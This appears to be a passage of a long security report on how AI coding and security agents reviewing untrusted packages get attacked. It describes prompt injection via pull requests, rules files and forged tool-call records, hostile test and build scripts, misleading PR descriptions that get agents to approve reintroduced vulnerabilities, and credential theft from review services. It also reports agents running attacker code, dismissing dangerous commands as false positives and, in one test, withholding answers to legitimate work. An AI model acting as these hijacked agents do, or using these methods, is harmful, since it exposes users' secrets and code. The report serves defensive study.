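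An attacker can also forge a record of the agent's own past actions. Choi and colleagues wrote a pull request description that imitated the record of a tool call and its result. The agent concluded that it had already fetched the code changes and found them harmless, so it merged the real, malicious changes without reading them. Commercial code review services face the same problem.

### Code that the job requires the agent to run

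Suppose no planted text or forged data could fool the model. If the engineer asks it whether one of her 200 packages passes its own tests, it has to run those tests, which a stranger wrote. They run under the agent's account and can obtain the role's credentials. The attacker then has a program running on the machine, even though the model followed its instructions and misunderstood nothing.

Installing or building a project can run a repository's code, just as testing it can. Package managers can run a package's install scripts. Build tools execute the project's build files. A Python test runner imports the project's modules, which can run code before the first test begins. An engineer can turn off install scripts in npm, the main JavaScript package manager, but the build and the tests would still run the package's code.

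An agent could stop some attacks by reading the code first and refusing to run anything suspicious. In the 0DIN demonstration, however, the script fetched the hostile command while running, so the command wasn't in the code beforehand. Most projects also install other packages, which may install more, and the agent would have to read those too.

The engineer wants to know whether the packages contain malware, so she can have the agent read them without running them. She would lose evidence of what a package does when it runs. She would also need to enforce the rule outside the model, for example by giving the agent no shell, because planted text might override an instruction in the prompt. Most users of coding agents don't have this option. An agent that repairs failing tests, for instance, has to run the code.

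A program that runs during one job can also leave behind code that runs in a later one. Datadog Security Labs mentions three malicious npm packages that installed session-start hooks for Claude Code. The hooks then ran whenever someone reopened an affected project. If all 200 packages share a machine and an account, the tests in one package could add a hook to another package's folder. The agent would then start the attacker's program when it opened the second package, even if that package was harmless when it arrived.

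### What consent prompts can stop

Coding agents ask the user once per project whether to trust the folder, and during the work they ask for approval of particular actions, such as shell commands. In an unattended run, nobody is there to answer either question.

| How the attacker's program starts | Folder trust | Approval of commands | Unattended run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project settings start it | Works if the user declines and the tool waits for the answer | Usually no question, since the tool starts the program itself | Depends on the tool's defaults |
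| The model follows planted text or forged data | Little help, since the text may come from an issue or a web page | Works if the reviewer recognises the danger | Depends on automatic checks and limits on commands |
| The agent builds, installs or tests the project | Declining generally means giving up the job | The reviewer sees only a routine command | The routine command runs if the rules allow it |

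Folder trust is most useful against project settings, but users may not know what they are accepting. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* compared Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI in spring 2026. In all four, pressing Enter once at the trust prompt could start a project's MCP servers, because "yes" was the default. Gemini CLI listed the servers by name, and Cursor CLI gave a general warning about them. Claude Code and Copilot CLI asked only whether the user trusted the folder. Claude Code 2.1 had replaced an earlier dialog that warned about MCP servers and let the user turn them off.

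Anthropic reviewed Adversa's report and declined to treat the issue as a vulnerability. In its view, a user who trusts a folder has consented to the project's whole configuration. Adversa, which sells AI security services, accepted that Anthropic could set the boundary there but argued that people can't consent to something the dialog doesn't mention. Anthropic has since documented a separate approval prompt for a project's MCP servers, though some kinds of session skip it.

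A clearer dialog would help someone opening a colleague's project more than it would help the engineer with 200 packages. She is having the packages checked because she doesn't trust them, but the tool may not work normally until she says she does. Datadog advises treating the decision to trust a project like running its setup script, and trusting one only on a disposable machine without sensitive credentials.

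Approving each command has a different weakness, because people stop reading the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of them. Most of those commands were probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Hyrax reports a more direct test, in which Anthropic's human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic classifier that now reviews most of Claude Code's actions stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic was making the case for that classifier, but the decline among the testers fits how people usually click through warnings.

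Even an attentive reviewer can approve the wrong command. When Choi and colleagues forged the maintainer's comment, all three agents asked for approval before running the command. They also displayed the model's reasoning, including the claim that a maintainer had recommended the command. A developer could have discovered the forgery by opening the issue on GitHub, but that would have meant doing the work they had given to the agent.

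Checking the command offers little protection during a build or test run, because the engineer asked for that command and the danger is in the code it runs. A classifier that judges the command has the same difficulty. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic warned that its classifier might allow some risky actions, for instance when Claude lacks context about the environment, and recommended running the mode in isolated environments.

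When an agent runs unattended, nobody is there to answer a trust prompt, so the tool's defaults apply. Gemini CLI used to trust every folder automatically in unattended runs, including in pipelines that review strangers' pull requests. The GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) gives the resulting flaws a severity of 10.0, the maximum. An attacker could run code by putting hostile environment variables in the project's settings. Gemini CLI also ignored detailed limits on shell commands in the mode that approved every action, so an engineer who had allowed one harmless command had in effect allowed all of them. Google's April 2026 update requires explicit trust in unattended runs and enforces the command limits in that mode too.

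Claude Code shows its trust dialog only in interactive sessions. Adversa tested the official tool for running Claude Code in GitHub's automated pipelines and found that it started a project's MCP servers without asking for approval. The test server collected every environment variable on the machine, including a dummy secret Adversa had planted.

Copilot CLI takes the safer approach. Squad's *Copilot CLI Non-Interactive MCP Trust Gate* reports that version 1.0.59 skips a project's MCP file in unattended runs because nobody is there to confirm that the project is trusted. However, Squad, a tool for running Copilot automatically, adds an option that loads the file anyway because its users need their MCP servers to work. Copilot's safe default therefore no longer applies when Squad starts it.

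An engineer can also stop project settings from loading without relying on a prompt. Adversa recommends central settings that a repository can't override, with MCP servers either switched off or limited to an approved list. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's "bare" mode starts without hooks, MCP servers, plugins or the project's standing instructions. For an overnight run through 200 packages, this would remove many of the ways a project can start a program before the model reads anything. The agent would still read the packages' text, and if its job includes running their tests, any hostile test would run with the agent's access.

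## Are security agents harder to protect than coding agents?

The three routes of attack work against both coding and security agents, but a security agent handles hostile code more often because its job is to find it. An engineer who checks 200 packages for malware knows that some may be hostile, while a developer who asks an agent to fix failing tests usually trusts the project. A security agent may also work through hundreds of projects overnight with nobody watching. To confirm that a flaw is real, it may have to build the project and trigger the flaw. An agent that tests a running system also needs network access to it, and some testing tools need administrator rights.

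On the other hand, a security agent often needs less access. A coding agent has to change the project, and it commonly works in the developer's own copy, on a machine that holds the developer's keys. A security agent may need only a copy of the code and somewhere to write a report, so the engineer can delete the machine afterwards. AWS recommends read-only, least-privilege access for any agent that reads untrusted content, with a separate agent to carry out trusted actions. AWS's own Security Agent, which reviews pull requests, reports its findings and leaves the merge decision to a person.

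A well-designed security agent can therefore be easier to contain than a coding agent, even though it is more likely to need it. But several real security agents have had far more access than their jobs required.

### When the attack looks like part of the job

A security task can give an attacker a plausible pretext for getting an agent to run malicious code. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf demonstrated this in July 2026 in the AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief*. To a copy of the Python library geopy, they added a malicious program, a script that started it, and harmless source code that seemed to match the program. A few lines in the README recommended the script as a security checker. They then asked Claude Code and Codex to security-test the library. Both agents inspected the added files, judged them safe and ran the malicious program.

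Claude Code ran in its automatic mode and Codex in a similar one called auto-review. Milanov and Khlaaf built the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it also worked unchanged on Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In some runs, Sonnet 5 detected that the added files weren't part of the official library, and Opus 4.8 detected that the program didn't match its supposed source code, but both still ran the program.

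The AI Now Institute contrasts this with a cruder attempt by the maintainer of jqwik, a Java testing library, who added text telling agents to delete tests and code. Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but other agents didn't. Deleting code is unrelated to most tasks, while running a security checker is a normal part of security testing.

Milanov and Khlaaf say they repeated the attack successfully many times, but they give no success rate. They also didn't try to break out of a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach). A reply, *The Friendly Fire Exploit* (2026), argues that Codex's default settings would block the attack chain. Milanov and Khlaaf cite two recent flaws in Claude Code's own sandbox in answer to the general point that sandboxing would stop such an attack. Those flaws show that a sandbox can fail, but an attacker would still need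 a flaw that works on the version the engineer is running.

Penetration-testing agents, which attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, can fall for a similar trick. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested an agent framework called CAI against a hostile web server. In their main example, the server returned a page that presented an encoded command as a vulnerability. The agent decoded the command to see what it did, then prepared to run it. Running it would have given the server's owner control of the agent's machine, but the researchers stopped the agent first. In another example, the agent sent the server its environment variables, including an API key.

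The researchers tried 14 variants of the attack ten times each, and 128 of the 140 attempts (91.4%) succeeded, in about 20 seconds on average. The success rate ranged from 70% for instructions disguised as comments or documentation to 100% for the most direct commands. The paper also gives an overall figure of 100%, which counts variants rather than attempts. After the researchers added containers, filters and checks on the agent's inputs and outputs, none of the 140 attempts succeeded. But at least one filter matches wording from the test attacks themselves, so this result is weak evidence of protection against attacks the filters' designers hadn't seen.

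The study covers one framework, which Mayoral-Vilches's company develops, and doesn't name the model, so the engineer can't use the 91.4% to predict how a current agent would do. Neither this study nor the geopy one gave the same attack to an agent with an ordinary coding task, so they show that a security task can help an attacker but don't measure how much.

Prompt injection works against attackers' AI agents as well as defenders'. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024) proposed using it as a defence against attackers' agents.

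### Review services with too much access

CodeRabbit is a commercial service that reviews pull requests with AI. In January 2025, a researcher at Kudelski Security got it to run his code without deceiving the model.

Besides the model, CodeRabbit ran dozens of static analysis tools, which look for mistakes in code without running it. One of them, RuboCop, accepts settings from the repository, and those settings can tell it to load extra code. In *How We Exploited CodeRabbit*, Amiet (2025) describes submitting a pull request with such a settings file and a short program. When CodeRabbit ran RuboCop on its production server, RuboCop loaded the program, which sent the server's environment variables to Amiet. Meanwhile, CodeRabbit's model correctly flagged a critical security risk in its review of the same pull request, but nothing connected that warning to RuboCop, which was running the code.

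The environment variables included a database password, API keys for Anthropic and OpenAI, and the private key of CodeRabbit's GitHub app. The fields for AWS keys were blank. Anyone with the private key could create access tokens for more than 80,000 installations of the app, with permission to read and change code, including in private repositories. Each token lasted ten minutes at most, but the key could create new ones at any time. Amiet puts the reach at one million repositories, a figure from CodeRabbit's website. He notes that it probably includes projects on other platforms, so the GitHub key alone may have reached fewer. He tested the key on only a couple of installations, to avoid disrupting the service.

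According to CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025), RuboCop was the only tool the company ran outside its sandbox. CodeRabbit disabled RuboCop within an hour, replaced the exposed credentials within three hours and moved RuboCop into the sandbox within twelve. It found no sign of any other unauthorised access, and it added automatic checks to keep services from running outside the sandbox again. Amiet also advises giving such tools no environment variables and limiting or cutting off their network access. He considers it hopeless to try to block every feature through which dozens of changing tools might run code.

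In April 2025, Amiet found a more powerful key at Qodo, another review service, by using a settings file in his own repository to make the service reveal its environment variables (Amiet, 2026, *How We Exploited Qodo*). They included an AWS access key with full administrator permissions, which a program that comments on pull requests doesn't need. Qodo fixed the flaw but didn't replace the key, so an attacker who copied it in April could still have used it about five months later, when Amiet obtained the same key through a different flaw. Qodo then said that the key belonged to a development environment without customer data. When Amiet pointed out that several secrets in that account had "prod" in their names, Qodo replied that it had misnamed them.

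An agent without a shell can still expose credentials. Microsoft (2026) found that Claude Code's GitHub tool removed secrets from the environment of shell commands, but its file-reading tool could still open a system file containing them. Anthropic has since blocked access to such files. Microsoft advises treating any AI workflow that reads untrusted GitHub content as high-risk if it also has secrets, file-reading tools or a way to communicate externally.

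An agent that can only write a report can still leak secrets if the attacker can read the report. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes an attack that the security engineer Aonan Guan calls "Comment and Control". Text in the title of a pull request made Claude Code Security Review, Anthropic's review tool for GitHub, run commands and post credentials as if they were a security finding.

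Anthropic's *Claude Code Security Review* warns that the tool is "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and says to use it only on trusted pull requests. It recommends requiring a maintainer's approval before the review runs on an outside contributor's code. Limiting the tool to trusted pull requests excludes much of the code for which a project would most want a security review. The AI Now Institute goes further and advises against letting any agent read untrusted data if the agent can run arbitrary code or if people will use its output for security decisions. The second condition would rule out the engineer's whole project, even with an agent that has no shell and no credentials.

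### False clean reports

That second condition addresses a harm that isolation can't prevent. An attacker who wants to get a malicious package into the company's software may only need to make the agent report the package as clean. The company then installs the package itself, so the attacker doesn't need the agent's credentials.

In Checkmarx's *Bypassing Claude Code*, for example, researchers wrote a few lines of JavaScript that would give a remote computer control of the machine, and labelled the dangerous command as a safe demonstration. Claude Code's security review detected the command but dismissed it as a false positive, citing the label, the test directory and the simulated-sounding names of the project's dependencies. It reported no new vulnerabilities. In other tests, the review wrote and ran its own test cases, one of which ran a live database query to find out what a badly named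 function did. Checkmarx sells competing code scanners, but it also credits Claude Code with finding some logic flaws that traditional scanners usually miss.

Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, ran a larger test on Claude Code and CodeRabbit. They took 33 known vulnerabilities from 20 real projects, reversed the fixes, and submitted each reversal as a pull request in a private copy of the project. The results depended on how they described the change:

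| Description of the change | Claude Code approved | CodeRabbit approved |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 of 17 | 3 of 16 |
| Persuasive, written once by a language model | 8 of 17 | 7 of 16 |
| Persuasive, revised after each rejection, up to ten times | 17 of 17 | 15 of 16 |

Fixed phrases, such as a claim that an expert had written the code, gave the attacker no lasting advantage and sometimes led the reviewer to treat the change as suspicious. The revised descriptions worked because they answered the reviewer's objections. One included a false mathematical proof that users couldn't bypass an access check, and the reviewer rated the change 10 out of 10 for security. Each revision cost less than $2 on average. When Alexopoulos and colleagues ran the reviews again on the approved changes, Claude Code approved them 76% of the time and CodeRabbit 66%. An attacker who uploads a package can test and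 revise it in the same way against a private copy of the agent, and the engineer sees only the final version.

Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *ALIBI*, found the same weakness in detectors that read code comments. Their attacker added false safety claims to 125 pieces of code, each with a bug that can crash a program, and revised the claims using the detector's explanations. More than 90% of the attacks succeeded against each of four detectors. Invented results from well-known analysis tools were among the most persuasive claims. The detectors used small or older models, such as GPT-4o, so attacks may succeed less often against current models. However, Thornton, cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), found that misleading comments had no significant effect on frontier models in a benchmark of 100 samples. The two findings may be compatible, since simple claims also failed against Claude Code,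 while arguments that an attacker had refined against it succeeded.

The best-supported defence is to keep the attacker's explanations away from the reviewer. When Alexopoulos and colleagues removed the descriptions, and where necessary the commit messages and comments, the reviewers stopped approving 28 of the 32 successful attacks. The other four had passed even with a plain description, three of them because of a bug in CodeRabbit. Wu and Nita-Rotaru found that telling the detector to distrust comments helped only a little, while analysing the code without comments in a separate step, or filtering out claims that the code didn't support, helped much more.

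The engineer could first have the agent review each package with its README and comments removed. This would remove some useful context, and file names, function names and text inside the code can still mislead the agent, as in Checkmarx's example. A clean report would still be weak evidence that a package is safe.

### One hostile package among 200

On a shared machine, one package can also change what the engineer learns about the others. For example, the third package in her queue could be hostile, and its tests could start a program that keeps running under the agent's account.

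That program can write the third package's report itself, so she gets no warning. It can then wait for package 57, which comes from the same attacker, and replace its files with harmless ones before the agent reads them. It could also add malicious code to a competitor's package so that the agent reports it as malware. If she uses a repository token to download package 120, the program can copy the token when it reaches the instance. The program can also change the reports on packages 1 and 2, which are already in S3, if the instance's role can overwrite them.

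If the order is random and exactly one package is hostile, an average of 99.5 packages come after it. With k hostile packages, the first comes at position 201 ÷ (k + 1) on average. For three, that is about position 50, so the agent checks about 150 more packages on a machine that an attacker may control. If the role can overwrite old reports, all 200 reports are in doubt wherever the hostile package comes. So if she learns a month later that one package was malicious, she has to check the whole batch again on clean machines.

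An agent that only reads the packages has a smaller version of this problem. Text planted in package 3 can influence the agent's verdict on package 4 if the agent checks both in the same conversation or keeps notes or memory between runs.

Qodo's service had a flaw of this kind. In his second attack, Amiet used three repositories of his own. The service copied files from one to answer a question about another, and briefly kept them in a temporary folder. Settings in the third repository then made the service load and run a program from that folder. The attack worked on the second try, on the production server that handled customers' repositories. Amiet didn't touch another customer's review, but the attack shows that files fetched for one project could run during the review of another. Qodo has fixed the flaw. CodeRabbit, which also handles many customers' code, now encrypts its cached copies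 with a different key for each customer, according to its *Our security posture*.

Giving each package its own machine would stop package 3's program from reaching the files, tools and tokens used for the others. But it wouldn't protect the reports in S3 if all 200 machines shared a role that could overwrite any report.

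## How often do these attacks succeed, and do they happen in practice?

Published success rates for attacks on coding agents range from 0% to more than 80%, partly because models have improved and partly because researchers have put the hostile material in different places, given the agents different jobs and counted different things as success. There is less evidence about real attacks. People do plant instructions for agents on GitHub, but rarely, and few public cases end in a confirmed theft.

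### Rules files in 2025

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) was one of the first large tests of these attacks. The researchers wrote 314 attack instructions covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' methods, and put each into a rules file of the kind developers download. A script loaded an open-source project in Cursor or GitHub Copilot, asked the agent to refactor the code according to the rules, and logged its terminal commands for up to three minutes. The attacker controlled only the rules file, but both editors could run commands without approval.

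In automatic mode, where Cursor chooses the model, it followed between 66.9% and 84.1% of the instructions, depending on which of five projects was open. Instructions to obtain credentials worked 68.2% of the time on average in this mode. In a comparison of specific models on one project, Cursor followed 69.1% of the instructions with Claude Sonnet 4 and 76.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Copilot followed 52.2% with Claude and 41.1% with Gemini.

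Success was defined loosely: an attack counted if what the agent ran contained a fifth of the expected command's words, and sometimes fewer. But when two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, 89.6% of the successes had carried out the whole malicious action, so a strict count would lower the top figure only to about 75%. The wording of the attack mattered much more. In a side test with 20 instructions, at least 15 worked however the user phrased the request, but one plainer version of the attack text never worked and another worked only once.

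The researchers ran each test once, on models from the first half of 2025, and newer models resist this kind of text much better. But an attacker whose text works probably still doesn't need to know how the machine is laid out. In their 2026 follow-up, Liu and colleagues describe an assistant that had received a planted instruction to find cloud credentials. It started searching the whole disk, then switched to the home directory because the search was slow.

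### The same text in two places

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on GitHub itself. The researchers' software creates a temporary repository, installs an automated workflow that runs an agent, submits the attack, and checks what happened. The attacker is an outsider who can open a pull request or post an issue but has no rights in the project. The researchers ran eleven attacks, five times each, on workflows for Claude, Codex, Gemini and Cline (an open-source coding agent). A theft counted as successful only if the secret appeared in the repository. A model judged whether reviews had been misled, and the researchers checked each verdict.

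At least one serious attack succeeded against each provider's agent. The table shows how many attacks worked on each model, excluding one that only increased the project's AI bill.

| Model | Text in a pull request or issue | Text in a rules file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
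| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Malicious instructions work better in the rules file than in the pull request's description because the workflow copies the attacker's version of the file onto the machine, and the agent loads it as standing instructions. One instruction to reveal the Gemini API key failed in all five runs on each Gemini model when it was in the description, but succeeded in all five when it was in the rules file.

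Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both routes, which is progress, but five runs are too few to establish a low success rate. Isbarov and colleagues calculate that zero successes in five runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 43.4%. The result also doesn't show whether the models would resist attacks worded differently.

The success of some attacks also depended on the platform. Token theft through the pull request's description failed on GitHub and GitLab but succeeded every time on Hugging Face. Two of the Claude Code attacks worked on all three platforms when placed in a rules file.

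The researchers also checked whether simulated tests would have predicted these results. They tried the same 69 attack routes, 14 of which had worked on GitHub, in three well-known benchmarks. AgentDojo detected 4 of the 14 and the other two detected none, mainly because their simulated shells held no real credentials to steal. A simulated cloud machine without a metadata service would miss attacks for the same reason, since an agent could follow the attacker's instructions and find no IAM role.

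Some easy workflow changes helped against the nine attacks that arrived through pull requests. A one-line setting that stops GitHub's copying step from leaving an access token on disk reduced the number that succeeded from nine to six without harming ordinary reviews. Also restricting the agent's tools and deleting rules files reduced it to two. Only refusing to review outsiders' contributions stopped all nine, which isn't an option for the engineer with 200 strangers' packages.

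### The same repository with different requests

*Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that engineer's situation because its attacker can change any file in the repository. The researchers put code that steals a secret into a build file or a test file in 20 real projects, then ran Codex with GPT-5.4 and no approval prompts. They tested each project with every combination of two versions of the attack, four tasks, four ways of phrasing the request and three sets of extra instructions, for a total of 1,920 runs. An attack succeeded if the planted secret reached a server standing in for the attacker's. They also used GPT-4o to check each transcript for whether the agent had warned the user.

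The secret leaked in 45.5% of runs when the user asked the agent to run the tests, 24.9% for setting up the project, 14.8% for adding a feature and 8.6% for fixing a bug. GPT-5.4 resisted every text attack in the GitInject table, but here the attack didn't depend on persuading the model.

Reading the poisoned file first didn't help much. Among runs in which the agent had read it, Zhu and colleagues found that the secret still leaked in 51.3% when the job was running tests, and the agent warned the user in 11.3%. When the job was setting up the project, the secret leaked in 26.4% and the agent warned the user in 35.7%. The researchers think the agent treats build files as something to check and test files as something to run. In one project, it spotted a suspicious install script during setup, but in the testing job it ran the poisoned test file and went on fixing errors and rerunning the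 tests.

Extra security instructions produced more warnings but no significant drop in thefts, often because the warning came after the code had run. An engineer who reads the log the next morning would still learn about the theft, but by then the attacker would have had the secret all night.

Very terse requests lowered the odds of theft by about 29%, but they are a poor defence. The paper offers two explanations for the drop: the agent explored more and found the hostile file, or it did less and never reached it. The one transcript described in detail supports the second, since the agent ran two test commands instead of six.

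Running tests was also the riskiest job in all the smaller comparisons, which covered GPT-5.5, OpenCode (another agent), and Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6. Claude Code again lost the secret least often. In all of these runs, the hostile program could contact its server, so the rates apply to a machine without egress control.

### What the developers report

AI companies publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. How to interpret these results depends heavily on whether the attacker in the test could adapt. OpenAI noted in its December 2025 card for GPT-5.2 that its prompt injection tests came from the same data as the model's training, so they couldn't measure how the model would handle new attacks.

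Anthropic tests its models with adaptive attackers, which change their text in response to the model's behaviour, and reports results for coding separately from other uses. According to Digital Applied (2026), 0.41% of adaptive attacks succeeded in June 2026 coding tests of Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario.

The older Opus 4.6 did better than either, with no successful attacks in 200 coding attempts, according to VentureBeat. These figures don't establish a trend, because the later attacks may have been stronger or Opus 4.8 may have been easier to fool. Opus 4.6 was far more vulnerable when it operated a graphical interface. With extended reasoning and no added safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

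OpenAI now generates attacks with GPT-Red, a model it trained for the purpose, partly because its latest models had already passed most of the usual tests (OpenAI, *GPT-Red*, 2026). TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that hostile instructions in material GPT-5.6 read succeeded 3.77% of the time against the Sol version, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. For October's GPT-6 models, 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* reports resistance scores of 97.13% for Sol and 95.80% for Luna, so about 3% and 4% of attacks still succeeded. GPT-Red learned from its own successes during training, but these rates are averages over attempts, so they don't measure how many tries an attacker would need against one target.

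Anthropic and OpenAI released Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 in November 2026, so all these rates belong to slightly older models.

A low average success rate also doesn't protect against one good attack, because a real attacker would use the attack that works best. In *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code*, veganmosfet (2026) asked Fable 5 to summarise a repository that contained only a simple README, and found that the agent could run untrusted code without asking. In two of ten trials the agent inspected the code carefully and refused, and in four the safety classifiers reacted. The researcher thought Fable 5 was probably more robust than Opus 4.8. Ten trials of one attack can't contradict the 0.41% average.

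### From one package to 200

The chance of at least one success in a batch depends both on how many packages are hostile and on how often a hostile one succeeds. Call the share of hostile packages h, and the chance that a hostile package succeeds s. If the packages are independent, the chance of at least one success in 200 is

P = 1 − (1 − h × s)²⁰⁰

The table below is an illustration. The success rates come from the tests above, and the shares of hostile packages are assumptions.

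| Chance that a hostile package succeeds | 1% of packages hostile | 10% hostile | All hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41% (adaptive coding attacks on Fable 5) | 0.8% | 7.9% | 56% |
| 2.87% (planted instructions, GPT-6 Sol) | 5.6% | 44% | 99.7% |
| 45.5% (hostile tests, Codex with GPT-5.4) | 60% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

If 1% of packages are hostile, the engineer has two hostile packages on average. If her agent only reads the packages, a model as resistant as Fable 5 was in Anthropic's tests keeps the risk of theft below 1%. If the agent also runs their tests, a theft is more likely than not. At least on these numbers, not running the code reduces the risk more than choosing a better model does.

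VentureBeat's figures for Opus 4.6 cast doubt on the independence assumption. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, but the actual figure after 200 attempts was 78.6%. Attacks evidently failed every time in some scenarios and succeeded early in others. GitInject's results also cast doubt on independence, since all five runs of each attack on GitHub had the same outcome.

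If all 200 packages carried the same attack, and it worked either every time or never against this model, the chance of at least one success would be 0.41% instead of 56%. But a success would mean 200 compromised packages instead of one or two.

Other kinds of dependence only increase the engineer's risk. If an attacker has already refined a package against the same agent, s for that package is close to 1, whatever the average is. On a shared machine, one successful attack can also compromise the packages that follow.

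### How often attackers try it

The unknown in that calculation is h. The best evidence about attempts comes from *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026), which searched GitHub for text, mostly in HTML comments, that the website hides from people but passes to agents. The study scanned 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments from August 2025 to September 2026, including every public issue and pull request created in the last four months of that period. Two language models screened the hidden text, a further check removed anything copied from a project's own templates, and people reviewed the remaining 5,251 items.

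They confirmed 2,281 cases of hidden text addressed to AI, about 16 per million items:

- 1,519 (67%) came from projects directing their own agents
- 374 (16%) steered what an agent wrote, for example by asking for reviews in Japanese
- 345 (15%) restricted agents or asked them to identify themselves
- 43 (2%) were attacks on somebody else's agent, or about one in 3.3 million items

Human reviewers confirmed only 32 of the 1,019 reviewed items that the second model had labelled as attacks. A company that counts attacks with a classifier alone could overstate them thirtyfold.

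In the largest group, an agent might post a hidden note claiming an issue so that the project's other agents leave it alone. This practice grew fivefold relative to new issues and pull requests between June and September 2026. Anyone who can comment can write the same kind of note, and 47 of the notes recorded an approval or a skipped check. Nakibly and Babo found no attacker copying a project's real notes, but didn't test whether the agents check who wrote a note.

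There were only 43 attacks, but many were targeted. Nineteen tried to steal secrets. Twenty-four addressed the project's own agent, usually one that sorts new issues, and nine named that agent's real tools or output fields, so the attacker had probably read the workflow first. Of the 43 attacks, 19 were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Some may have been the work of security researchers, since six sent data to services that bug hunters often use. In November, 34 of the 43 were still online, where any agent could read them.

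Nakibly and Babo then gave the 43 attacks to five current models with simulated tools. GPT-5.6 Luna carried out 8 of them (19%), at least in part. GPT-5.6 Terra and the 5.5 versions of Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus carried out none. However, Opus returned no answer in 22 cases, which also stops the legitimate work. Removing the HTML comments stopped every attack. In OpenAI's own tests, Luna had been slightly more resistant than Terra, so the models may rank differently on another set of attacks. The 19% is a rough indication because each model gave a single response and the prompts only approximated the real workflows.

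One in 3.3 million is the wrong value for h in the formula because that figure covers only hidden text in issues, pull requests and comments. It leaves out visible text, commit messages, source code and rules files, which make up most of what an agent reads in a package. It also excludes hostile tests and install scripts. A separate scan of README files found attacks in 4 of the 2 million most-starred repositories and in none of 250,000 new ones.

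Other sources look much worse. Liu and colleagues cite a scan by the security company Snyk of 3,984 agent skills (downloadable instructions for agents), which found critical security problems in 13.4%. Not all of those were attacks. Of the skills that Snyk confirmed as malicious, 91% combined prompt injection with ordinary malware. The engineer's h depends on where her packages come from, and she is presumably checking them because she doesn't know h.

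### Demonstrations, flaws and thefts

Most of the evidence comes from demonstrations in which researchers attacked their own repositories, used planted secrets, or stopped once they had shown that a real service was vulnerable, as Amiet did with CodeRabbit and Qodo. These cases prove that an attack can work in a particular setup.

Flaws with public identifiers, such as those in Amazon Q and Claude Code, existed in released products, but an identifier is not evidence that anyone exploited the flaw against a customer before it was fixed.

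The 43 GitHub attacks were real attempts by strangers, as were the three malicious npm packages that installed hooks for Claude Code. But Nakibly and Babo measured what people posted, not what the targeted agents did with it, so their data don't show whether anything was stolen.

The clearest completed attack in this literature is the one on Cline. On February 17, 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of its command-line tool on npm. Isbarov and colleagues cite Cline's post-mortem as an example of prompt injection in a GitHub workflow leading to credential theft. The known result was the rogue release, not the use of an AWS role.

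None of these cases includes every step from a hostile repository, through an AI agent, to the credentials of an EC2 instance's role. The Capital One intruder stole a role's credentials in 2019, but did so through a misconfigured firewall. Amiet extracted an AWS administrator key from Qodo's review service, but this was research, and the key was in an environment variable. Researchers have shown each step separately, and the last step, stealing the role's credentials, needs no new technique.

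The lack of a known case could mean that attackers still have easier ways into cloud accounts, or that companies haven't traced such thefts to their source. To trace one, an investigator would have to connect the thief's AWS requests to one package that an agent tested days earlier on a machine that may no longer exist.

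## What can an attacker do with the credentials?

An attacker who controls a program on the agent's machine can do anything the role's policy allows. Those permissions often give access to passwords, keys and other roles, which have permissions of their own. If the engineer checking 200 packages gives her instance an overly broad role, one hostile test script could let an attacker take over her company's whole AWS account.

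### On the agent's machine or somewhere else

Requests that a hostile program or a hijacked agent sends to AWS from the instance look like the agent's normal work, because they come from the same role and network address, and often from the same command-line tool. The engineer's agent fetches archives from S3 all night, so only the bucket and file names distinguish a request for a backup of the customer database.

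Most harms don't require copying a key. As far as the role allows, a program running on the instance can read data, overwrite other packages' reports, delete data, start new machines and run up a bill for model calls. An attacker stealing data still has to get it off the machine, which egress control (limits on the addresses a machine can contact) can make harder, but sabotage and spending don't require that step.

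An attacker who copies the credentials to another computer can keep using them after the engineer deletes the instance, until they expire. The attacker can also use any tool, work from several computers at once, and avoid any monitoring software on the instance. But the requests then come from an unfamiliar address, which defenders can look for. For example, Elastic's rule *AWS Credentials Used from GitHub Actions and Non-CI/CD Infrastructure* detects a key used both on build machines and elsewhere. A rule like that can't catch an attacker who uses the credentials only on the instance.

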